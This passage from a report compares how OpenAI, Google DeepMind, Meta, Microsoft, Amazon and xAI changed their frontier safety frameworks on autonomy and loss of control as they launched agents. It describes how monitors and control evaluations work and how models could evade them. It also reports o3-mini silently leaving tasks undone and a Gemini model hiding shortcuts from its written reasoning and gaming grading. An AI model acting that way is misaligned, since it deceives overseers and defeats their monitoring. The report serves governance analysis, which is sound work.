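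The card rated deep research Medium for autonomy. Deep research was also the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for cybersecurity. It solved 68% of the SWE-bench problems and beat the earlier reasoning model o1 by 30% at reproducing staff code changes, but OpenAI still judged it poor at real-world machine-learning research. The company said it had used the time before the wider release for more testing, but paying customers had the product for three weeks before OpenAI published the evidence for its rating.

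The table of gaps below omits deep research because it is not an agent by the definition used here, although OpenAI calls it one. At launch, it read web pages and ran code in a sandbox with no internet connection, so it changed nothing outside the conversation.

OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards partly in response to o3-mini's Medium ratings, though the beta framework did not require this. But when the company dropped the Low and Medium labels in April, it said they had played no operational part in its preparedness work.

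### Autonomy leaves the tracked list

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was close to building systems that could do new science and were "increasingly agentic". It expected that these systems would soon be capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm. In the same version, OpenAI removed most of model autonomy from the list of risks that can block a release.

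OpenAI divided the old category into three. AI self-improvement remained a Tracked Category, alongside biological and chemical capability and cybersecurity. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories. To be tracked, a risk now has to meet five criteria:

- It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- It is measurable, so that tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
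- It is severe, meaning that it could plausibly reach the framework's very high threshold for harm.
- It is net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents its five criteria as a way to focus on capabilities with mature tests and ongoing safeguards. The company kept self-improvement because it considered a hard-to-track acceleration in AI progress plausible, new and possibly impossible to remedy. It judged the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication too immature, but did not go through the five criteria for either.

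OpenAI had been measuring replication all along, and had published scores for Operator in January and for deep research in February. But those tests covered only steps toward replication, and some were unreliable. When staff inspected the runs in which o3-mini had apparently passed a main task, they found that it had silently left major parts undone, in several cases by using an easier model than the one required.

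Version 2 also defines replication narrowly. The category covers only severe harm that a model could cause without any capability OpenAI tracks elsewhere, so a model that spread by hacking would come under cybersecurity. This weakens the complaint that nobody at OpenAI is now responsible for a self-copying model, but doesn't fully answer it, because the beta attached a duty to replication itself and rated any model that could survive in the wild as Critical, whatever else it could do. Immature tests are a reason to distrust a low score, which is arguably a reason to keep a precautionary threshold rather than drop it.

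### What a Research Category requires

For each Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model further, work on better tests, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes to the framework. A high score in one of these categories cannot by itself delay a launch.

Version 2 lists a "potential response" for each category. For replication, OpenAI would convert the risk into a Tracked Category. For long-range autonomy, it would require a safeguards report on misalignment if a model reached High or Critical in any Tracked Category.

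OpenAI seems to reason that autonomy is catastrophic only in combination with other dangerous capabilities. A model that can work alone for a week but cannot hack, help with pathogens or speed up AI research would have few ways to kill thousands of people. OpenAI applies this idea in the framework's cybersecurity section, where it warns that a model with both long-range autonomy and strong hacking skills could bypass sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

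A misalignment report can argue that the model lacks the ability to act alone, that it has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems oversee it effectively, or that its environment stops it from doing harm. Version 2 gives examples of evidence for each claim. For oversight, they include a second AI that watches the agent, human approval of its actions, and logs that nobody can edit. For the environment, they include limits on access to the internet, credentials and files.

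These examples are the closest the framework comes to rules about what an agent may access. But they apply only to models at High or above, and OpenAI stresses that they are illustrations, not a definitive list of what it will do.

Version 2 is stricter than the beta in one respect, because its testing rules explicitly cover any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. But it greatly loosens the requirements for models rated High on AI research. Under the beta, OpenAI could not release such a model to customers until mitigations lowered its rating to Medium. Version 2 still has a general rule that High systems need sufficient safeguards before deployment, but its specific guidelines for self-improvement list only security controls, which mostly protect the model from theft.

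The Critical threshold for research also changed. In the beta, a model reached it if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency. Version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator, which can be met only after the acceleration has been under way for months.

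Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release raises the baseline risk, so its own restraint prevents less harm. The company must first confirm that a rival has done this, say publicly that it is adjusting, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The difficulty is that OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions hold.

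### Operator before and after

Operator shows what the change meant in practice, because OpenAI switched its model five weeks after version 2 of the framework. On 23 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that a version of o3 would replace the model based on GPT-4o. The product still did the same job, clicking and typing on websites for a user.

In January, OpenAI tested whether Operator could acquire resources and gave it an autonomy rating. In May, OpenAI reasoned that Operator's new model was a variant of o3 with minimal extra training and so inherited o3's levels, which were below High for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. None of these categories describes a browser agent very well. The January rating had not constrained Operator either, but it had come with a table of results that showed outsiders how close the agent was to renting its own servers.

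### Codex

Codex, a cloud-based coding agent, launched as a research preview on 16 May 2025 and ran on a version of o3. OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini as the first models under version 2, and the Safety Advisory Group had found both below High in all three Tracked Categories.

The self-improvement threshold fits Codex well, because the engineering assistant in its definition would do a lot of writing and fixing code. It looks easier to reach than Anthropic's AI R&D-4 because it requires an assistant rather than a replacement, but it also triggers lighter obligations.

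Dating the self-improvement threshold is a matter of judgement, but the better starting point is the beta, which preceded Codex by 515 days. The beta already had a High threshold for machine-learning research, and OpenAI describes self-improvement as one part of the old autonomy category. On this dating, the framework led the product. If the version 2 threshold counts as new, it preceded Codex by only 31 days, and the framework tracked the product. As with Claude Code, the lead had no consequence at launch because the model was below the threshold.

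### Why ChatGPT agent counted as High

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, combined OpenAI's earlier tools. According to OpenAI, it had Operator's remote browser, a terminal with limited network access for running code, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. The terminal let it edit code and enter commands as text, tasks where screen-reading errors had particularly limited Operator in January. By the time ChatGPT agent launched, OpenAI no longer assigned autonomy levels.

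OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Under version 2 of the framework, a model is High if it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The rating required OpenAI to meet its High standards for security and for protection against misuse.

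So the framework did constrain an agent, but through its biology category. OpenAI's biological tests measure tool use as well as knowledge, because a person trying to make a pathogen has to find suppliers, order materials and run design software. In an early form of these tests, Operator reached the upload page of a DNA supplier's website in all ten attempts, but it could not reliably read long genetic sequences off the screen and succeeded in only 1% of tasks overall. The Critical threshold for biology goes further and is in effect an autonomy threshold, because it includes a model that can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a dangerous biological agent when people connect it to laboratory equipment.

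The biological threshold first appeared in the beta framework, 577 days before ChatGPT agent launched. I would not say this put the framework ahead of the product on autonomy, because the required safeguards address only part of what the product can do. A filter that stops an agent from ordering precursor chemicals would not stop it from deleting a folder or paying the wrong person.

The High biological rating also met the condition in the entry for long-range autonomy, so version 2 called for a safeguards report on misalignment as well, which could bring the agent's own behaviour under review.

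### Atlas and Dots

Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, followed on 21 October 2025. Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to re-examine an existing model if new features or deployment conditions mean that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. An agent in an everyday browser gives the user more to lose, because they may be signed in to email, shops and a bank, but it has much less effect on whether the model can help to make a weapon, attack a hardened network or speed up AI research. OpenAI could therefore properly conclude that the existing reports still applied.

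The same goes for Dots, the personal agents OpenAI launched in September 2026 and opened to many more subscribers on 2 December. They act through accounts the user connects. OpenAI had decided in August to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but by the time Dots launched, the company also had a second framework that dealt directly with loss of control.

### Loss of control gets its own tiers

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, to meet its duties under Californian and European law. It applies alongside the Preparedness Framework and has a much lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

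OpenAI defines loss of control in this document as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model evading its developer's or user's controls, or autonomously doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. There are three tiers.

- In tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but falls short of expert humans. It deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up with heavy prompting.
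- In tier 2, it roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks, such as a whole software project. It can also reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- In tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect, or rule out, that it is escaping human control. One example is a model that acquires resources while people are actively trying to stop it.

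The last example brings back much of what the beta had called Critical autonomy. Unlike the beta's levels, the tiers cover both how much a model can do and whether it can hide what it is doing. The second is probably more useful to assess for a company selling agents that work unwatched.

The tiers are a fairly loose constraint. OpenAI describes them as exploratory, apart from the risks of self-improvement, and expects that they may change substantially. Each tier combines skill with deception, so it is unclear where to place a model that works like an expert but cannot fool its monitors, which may well describe the typical agent product. The framework also doesn't tie particular safeguards to a tier. OpenAI commits more generally not to deploy a model without further mitigations if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

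With that commitment, the tiers count as a provision here because they describe what a model can do and a release depends on the outcome. A Research Category does not meet these criteria. So for ChatGPT agent and Atlas, the qualifying autonomy clause nearest in time came after the product launched.

### OpenAI's dates side by side

OpenAI carried Operator's browser over into ChatGPT agent. If that wider release counts as Operator's real launch, Operator's verdict changes from "led" to "lagged", because the framework no longer had an autonomy category by then. The range for Dots covers every possible launch day in September.

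| Product | Date | Nearest provision | Gap in days | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, research preview | 23 January 2025 | Model autonomy levels, beta (18 December 2023) | +402: led | No change before launch; demoted 82 days after it |
| Codex, research preview | 16 May 2025 | AI research threshold, beta (18 December 2023) | +515: led | Weakened: High in version 2 mainly requires security controls |
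| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Loss-of-control tiers, Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | −315: lagged | Weakened before launch: autonomy and replication became Research Categories |
| Atlas | 21 October 2025 | Loss-of-control tiers (28 May 2026) | −219: lagged | No change since ChatGPT agent |
| Dots, first release | September 2026 | Loss-of-control tiers (28 May 2026) | +96 to +125: led | Strengthened: new tiers, though mostly exploratory |
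| Dots, wider release | 2 December 2026 | Loss-of-control tiers (28 May 2026) | +188: led | No change since first release |
| All five products | 2025–2026 | Limits on what a customer's agent may access or do | Only illustrative examples in version 2: lagged | Examples added in April 2025, with no fixed duty |

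## How did Google DeepMind's framework change as Gemini became an agent?

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, dropped its threshold for autonomous replication ten weeks before OpenAI stopped tracking that risk in April 2025. Testers already had Google's first browser agent by then, but paying subscribers did not. Google DeepMind also added levels for models that might deceive their overseers, then declared those levels illustrative two weeks before releasing a computer use model. In April 2026, it attached real consequences to one of them. It had a threshold for AI research throughout, so its framework preceded its coding agents more clearly than its browser agents.

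### How a Critical Capability Level works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, centres on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), its capability thresholds for severe harm. Google sets each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so.

Google then runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold somewhat below the CCL, so that a model does not reach the CCL unnoticed between rounds of testing. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually combines security for the model's weights with deployment measures such as safety training and monitoring.

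Google's thresholds, like the other companies', apply to the model and not the product. Google partly compensates by testing models with the kind of tools and scaffolding that later products are likely to include.

### A replication threshold before Mariner

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* came out on 17 May 2024 and covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach "Autonomy level 1" if it could independently acquire resources and use them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware. Google classed this as a misuse risk because it worried that someone could give such a model a harmful task and that a lack of money or computers would not limit it.

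Google's commitments at this level were loose. If a model triggered the warning before safeguards were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or adopt other measures such as more precise tests. The company described several grades of safeguard but had not yet decided which grade each CCL required.

On 11 December 2024, Google announced Gemini 2.0 and two agents: Project Mariner, which operates the Chrome browser, and Jules, which works on a developer's code. Both went to small groups of trusted testers. The framework's autonomy level and its first machine-learning research level had both been published 208 days earlier. The research level is a better match for Jules than the autonomy level.

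Google published the framework before it introduced either agent. But the company was still piloting version 1.0 and aimed to implement it by early 2025. If the framework took full effect only then, testers probably had both agents first.

### Autonomy leaves the framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published on 4 February 2025, days before an international AI summit, dropped the autonomy domain and its replication threshold. The body of the document gives no reason for this. Two thresholds still have "autonomy" in their names, but neither mentions acquiring resources or running copies. "Machine Learning R&D autonomy level 1" is a new name for the existing level on automating all AI research, and the cyber autonomy level dates from version 1.0.

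A new section on "deceptive alignment" covered some of the same topics. Google used the term for AI systems that purposefully undermine human control, a risk it had listed in version 1.0 as a possible later addition. The section had two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal.

- At Level 1, a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control without further safeguards. Situational awareness here means working out and using details of its own deployment, and stealth means getting around basic oversight. The proposed safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.
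- At Level 2, Google cannot rule this out even with monitoring. It had no safeguard to propose and called this an area of active research.

These levels would probably cover a model that copied itself to escape its overseers. The autonomy level, however, had been written for a model that copied itself because a criminal told it to, and these levels would not cover that case because the model would only be following instructions.

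Google also set out how a developer could argue that a model was safe in this respect. The developer could show that the model was incapable of substantially undermining control or, failing that, that a monitor would catch it if it tried. The monitor would be tested with a "control evaluation", a red-teaming exercise against the safeguards. A model reaches Level 2 when neither argument holds. This defines Level 2 fairly clearly, although Google presented the method as something AI developers "should" do.

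Google loosened its wording on pauses at the same time. In version 1.0, Google said it "would" put work on hold or adopt other measures if safeguards were not ready, while in version 2.0 the response plan "may" include a hold.

Version 2.0 required an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is low enough, for any model that reached a misuse CCL. That category then included AI research. But Google needed the approval only before general availability, which is a large exception for agents because Mariner, Jules and the two products that followed all reached outsiders first as tests or previews.

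On 20 May 2025, Google opened Mariner to American subscribers on its most expensive plan and put Jules into public beta. The research level still matched Jules. For Mariner, the nearest provision was now Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which had been in force for 105 days. It barely qualifies as a provision because Google did not firmly promise to use the monitor, but Google did have to write a response plan and have a governance body approve it if a model triggered the alert for any CCL.

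Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model that spring, had reached none of the levels. Outsiders could not check this at first. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments, including at the Seoul summit. A spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release.

### Illustrative levels, fifteen days before computer use

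Version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, expanded the framework to cover misaligned models that interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* led with the danger that a model might stop people from turning it off or modifying it.

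The misalignment section in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) does not mention shutdown. It keeps both instrumental reasoning levels almost word for word but calls itself "illustrative only", and Google declined to set criteria for judging whether the risk was acceptable. The description of monitoring changed from "an effective mitigation" to "one possible mitigation", which Google might apply in high-stakes internal deployments. The section also drops the passage on safety cases and control evaluations.

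On 7 October, fifteen days later, Google released the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model to developers as a public preview. The model operates websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. As with Anthropic's computer use launch, Google's documents do not connect the weaker clause with the release.

Google tightened its rules for models that can do AI research. It moved this risk out of the misuse category. Flynn and colleagues explain that a model that good at research might also act without direction, and that Google would probably use it in its own development work. For a model at one of the research levels, Google now needed an approved safety case before any external deployment, including previews, and, for the first time, before large-scale internal use. The safety case had to cover the model's own tendencies as well as what a thief or malicious customer might do with it.

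The overview of version 3.0 lists "agency, tool use" among the abilities that Google must examine across all risks. Version 1.0 had already named both. But in version 3.0 Google removed the cyber autonomy level and renamed the research autonomy level "automation", so no threshold was called autonomy anymore. Flynn and colleagues describe the new definitions as sharper and aimed at the threats that most need strict governance.

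### From "could" to "has been"

Google made the research levels more demanding on itself once a model reached them. It also changed what counts as reaching them.

| Version | Acceleration of AI research | Full automation of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The model could significantly speed up research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | It could automate the whole process at a fraction of the cost of human labour |
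| 2.0 | The model can make, or has made, AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | It can automate the whole process at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | People have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | It can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost |

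The automation level now has a looser cost requirement, since the model no longer has to be much cheaper than people. The acceleration level has become harder to reach. Since version 3.0 of the framework, Google has counted an acceleration only after it has happened, whereas before it considered what a model could do. It has also dropped the example figure.

Google can reasonably use its own experience to judge the risk from a stolen model, because nobody else is likely to put much more effort into speeding up AI research. If a model has not accelerated Google's work, it probably would not do much more for a thief. But this approach fits badly with the new rule on internal use, which requires a safety case before a model is widely used at Google. A model would normally have to be in wide use there before it could speed up overall progress, so the rule depends heavily on the alert threshold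 triggering early enough.

Antigravity, a coding environment whose agents work in an editor, a terminal and a browser, entered public preview alongside Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. This was 550 days after Google DeepMind set its first research threshold. Google DeepMind published a separate report applying the framework to Gemini 3 Pro.

### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April 2026, introduced two Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers "Stealth and Situational Awareness". The second TCL's definition is nearly identical to that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, but Google must now act when a model reaches it.

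Google must periodically assess how much misalignment risk remains after its safeguards. It must judge that risk acceptable before releasing the model externally or using it internally for high-risk purposes. If internal use looks too dangerous, Google must add further safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. It can also judge the risk acceptable by concluding that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous.

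Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 has no successor. Google merged the misalignment and AI research domains and now relies on the research CCLs to catch severe misalignment risk. That works if the models best at evading a monitor are also the best at AI research. The two abilities probably rise together, but a model could become able to evade a monitor long before it could replace a research team. The framework would then classify it as a significant risk at most.

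Google also changed its criterion for internal deployments from "large scale" to "high-risk", meaning uses that could lead to severe harm. Its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. The new criterion would cover a ten-person team whose agent rewrites the company's access controls, but not thousands of employees using AI to summarise meetings. This seems a better test for agents, because a single session with the wrong permissions can do a lot of damage.

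The rule on retesting became looser. Under version 3.0, Google reassessed a later version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, Google does so only if it also believes the improvement could undermine its case for accepting the risk. Both rules depend on changes in the model, so a new product that gives the same model access to a customer's email and bank may need no new assessment. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, explicitly covers new features and deployment conditions. Google may also skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if its governance function accepts the risk.

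### An outside review of version 3.1

A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the update in a personal capacity. The review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it a meaningful improvement. It praises the tracked levels for making Google act before a risk becomes severe, and the higher security standard for misuse risks for adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The reviewer also found the risk process easier to follow and tentatively welcomed that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, did not write a separate framework for legal compliance.

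The reviewer's most important criticism for agents is that the stealth level is vague and that Google does not explain which tests would show that a model had reached it. Google has published suitable tests in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, which argues that a model that fails them very likely cannot scheme successfully once deployed. The tests help Google rule out this risk, but they do not settle what a partial success means.

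The review also criticizes the new governance section because it does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 named three councils that might approve a response plan, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which was also responsible for reviewing how the company implemented the framework. Version 3.0 replaced the names with "the appropriate governance function", and version 3.1 did not restore them.

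The reviewer also objects that Google promises to involve outside experts "as needed" without explaining when, and would like the company to publish something similar to Anthropic's Risk Reports. The framework doesn't define the boundary between significant and severe harm. The reviewer raises this about weapons, but it applies to the stealth level too, since Google previously listed the same ability as a critical level.

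### What Google reported about Gemini 4 Argon

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's next frontier model on 30 September 2026 and presented it as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defence. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that security teams got it first. General release followed on 13 October, the date on the model's card.

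Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both the research CCLs and the stealth TCL under the heading "Loss of Control". It also assesses loss of control and the model's alignment more broadly, including whether the model cheats or oversteps its task. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

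If Google is right, Argon has not reached the acceleration level. But that level requires "substantially" faster AI progress, with no figure given, so outsiders can't tell how much faster would be enough.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) contains Google's most useful evidence on stealth. It describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had learned to leave some of its shortcuts out of its written reasoning. This is a serious problem for Google's framework, because its main named safeguard at the stealth level is a monitor that reads that reasoning.

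For this reason, Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, but version 3.1 contains no rule against such penalties. According to Dragan and Popa, Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

The framework does not cover ordinary accidents. In June 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent that helps staff respond to problems such as unintended data deletion.

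Version 3.1 was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026, and the Argon report of October uses its levels.

### Google's dates side by side

The table leaves out the illustrative levels in version 3.0, as it does OpenAI's Research Categories. If those levels counted as a provision, the framework would have led on computer use, with a gap of +245 days. Argon is a model rather than an agent product, but it is the first major release in the table to which the stealth level applied.

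| Product | Date | Nearest provision | Gap in days | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Mariner, trusted testers | 11 December 2024 | Autonomy level 1, version 1.0 (17 May 2024) | +208: led | No change before the test; dropped 55 days after it |
| Jules, trusted testers | 11 December 2024 | Machine-learning research level 1, version 1.0 (17 May 2024) | +208: led | No change |
| Project Mariner, US subscribers | 20 May 2025 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, version 2.0 (4 February 2025) | +105: led | Mixed: new levels for deception, but no replication threshold |
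| Jules, public beta | 20 May 2025 | Machine-learning research level 1 (17 May 2024) | +368: led | Reworded in version 2.0, with a lower example figure |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, public preview | 7 October 2025 | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | −192: lagged | Weakened before launch: the earlier levels became illustrative |
| Antigravity, public preview | 18 November 2025 | Machine-learning research level 1 (17 May 2024) | +550: led | Mixed: acceleration level harder to reach, with stricter duties |
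| Gemini 4 Argon, limited release | 30 September 2026 | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL (17 April 2026) | +166: led | Mixed: binding duties at the first level, but no second level |
| All of these releases | 2024–2026 | Limits on what a customer's agent may access or do | None up to version 3.1: lagged | Restricting a model's access appears only as an example of a safeguard |

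## What did Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and developers without frameworks do?

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025, well after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only Meta launched an agent long after a clause that fits it took effect. Many other companies had no framework but sold agents, usually built on models from a supplier that had one.

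The dates below come from the list of versions that Zhu compiled.

| Company | Versions | Autonomy or AI research | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3 February 2025; 7 April 2026 | Only since version 2, as part of loss of control | Thresholds since version 2 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025; February 2026 | Four levels of "advanced autonomy" from the start | Named in 2026, without levels |
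| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | One threshold, for fully automated AI research | None |
| xAI | Drafts of 10 and 20 February 2025; 20 August 2025; 30 December 2025; 30 June 2026 | None | Covered from the first draft; no numerical limit since June 2026 |

### Microsoft's levels of autonomy

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which has the same title as OpenAI's later document, defines advanced autonomy as the ability to complete expert-level tasks independently, including AI research. The Microsoft version of February 2026 sets out four levels:

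- **Low.** The model completes a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person less than an hour.
- **Medium.** It completes tasks worth a few hours of human work, but a person has to step in when something complicated goes wrong.
- **High.** It does several days' worth of general work and recovers from complicated errors itself, or it handles the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert.
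- **Critical.** It automates the whole of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

Microsoft must bring a High or Critical model down to Medium before releasing it, and must pause work on the model if it can't. These levels describe agents better than most thresholds at other companies because they measure how long a model can do ordinary work unattended.

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building business agents. On 19 November 2024, 81 days before Microsoft's framework appeared, it gained a public preview of agents that start by themselves when something happens, such as an email arriving. These agents ran on OpenAI's models, but the framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops. Since 2026 it has also explicitly covered outside models that Microsoft fine-tunes using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Microsoft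 doesn't know the original figure, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the cut-off at about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Giving an OpenAI model instructions, company documents and permission to send email involves no fine-tuning, so an agent could handle every invoice in a business without triggering an autonomy assessment by Microsoft. Microsoft also has a wider programme, separate from the framework, that applies to all its AI systems. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a re-engineered standard behind that programme.

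Microsoft added loss of control to the risks its framework tracks in 2026, but it is still researching how to test for that risk and how much of it to accept, so this report classifies it as a risk named without a threshold. The 2026 framework also omits automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, which the 2025 version gave as an example of a safeguard.

### Amazon's single threshold

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has three thresholds, for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI R&D. A model reaches the AI R&D threshold if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon then may not release the model to the public without appropriate safeguards.

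This threshold is close to Microsoft's Critical level, and Amazon has no lower one. A model that did nine-tenths of the work of Amazon's researchers would not meet it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting a deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. That matters for this risk in particular because a model could automate research inside the company before any customer sees it.

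Amazon's main agent launch was Nova Act, a model and toolkit for building agents that operate a web browser. Amazon released it as a research preview on 31 March 2025, 50 days after the framework. The framework counts as having lagged, even though its timing tracked the product, because a clause about replacing AI researchers doesn't describe an agent that fills in booking forms.

### What Meta left out and then added

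Meta's first framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It had no threshold for autonomy, AI research or loss of control.

Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control in an unusual way. Meta treats the failure of today's means of control as the outcome to prevent, rather than trying to list the catastrophes that an uncontrolled AI might cause, many of which may be impossible to foresee. It has identified two such failures so far.

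The first is the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment. The company could lose it if AI development moved faster than Meta's testing, or if models behaved differently in tests and in use. The second is the ability to monitor a model in operation, which Meta could lose if the model disabled the monitor or hid its behaviour.

Meta tests models in two stages. A model reaches a checkpoint if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or can carry out a hidden side task without spoiling its main one. Meta must then run harder tests to see, for example, whether the model can do the research work of a senior engineer at Meta, or can identify a monitor and get around it undetected. If the model could substantially contribute to one of the threat scenarios, Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that bring the risk back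 down.

Meta also describes a fairly concrete sign that would show AI progress is speeding up. Models would have to saturate new benchmarks within six months of their release, in several fields, and do so for at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Like Google's acceleration level, this sign would appear only once a speed-up is under way, but outsiders can at least check scores on public benchmarks.

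Version 2 loosened the instruction for a High-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old version also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, but the default has moved towards release. Version 2 was also stricter in one respect, because Meta lowered the threshold for rating a model High or Critical. The model now generally has to "substantially contribute" to a threat, where before it had to "uniquely enable" one.

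Meta still has no threshold for autonomous replication. It lists this risk, along with a model stealing its own weights, among emerging threats that need more research, much as OpenAI does with its Research Categories.

### Muse and its monitor

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent with its own computer in the cloud. It can fill out forms, book travel and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app.

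The loss-of-control thresholds had been in force for 154 days, and they fit the product fairly well. Muse relies on a second agent, called the Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. A model that could disable or mislead its monitor would defeat that arrangement, and the second group of tests checks for this ability. Meta chose to build the Sentinel, which the framework doesn't require.

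It is less clear how recent the test results were. In April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reported that the Muse Spark model lacked the autonomous capability needed to pose loss-of-control risks. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 six days before the agent's launch and said the update significantly improved coding and agentic work. Under version 2, new tools or agent scaffolding can require a new safety report if they materially increase a model's relevant abilities. This is closer to a rule about products than anything in Google's framework. But Meta decides whether a change is material, and if it isn't, the old rating still applies.

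### xAI's honesty test

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has never set a threshold for autonomy or AI research. It has measured how often a model lies.

xAI measures dishonesty with MASK, a benchmark that asks a model a question neutrally, asks it again under pressure to answer falsely, and compares the two answers. xAI (2025) suggested a dishonesty rate below 50% in its first draft and made that limit a condition of release in its framework of 30 December 2025.

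xAI's limit on lying is useful because most thresholds concern what a model can do, while an agent working unwatched also needs to be inclined to behave. A single number is also easy to check. But half is a very lax limit, and lying in a conversation is only loosely related to actions such as running a command without permission. xAI itself warns that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Meta also uses MASK, with an illustrative minimum score of 40%, which looks even more lenient if the score measures honesty. But Meta uses it as one of several checks on models that have already shown some ability to act alone.

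The first draft contained more measures for agents than later versions. It gave example limits for how much a model values power and how willing it is to let people change its values. It also suggested a system of IDs for AI agents, so that websites could recognise them and people could respond when one caused trouble. The December version included neither the example limits nor the ID system.

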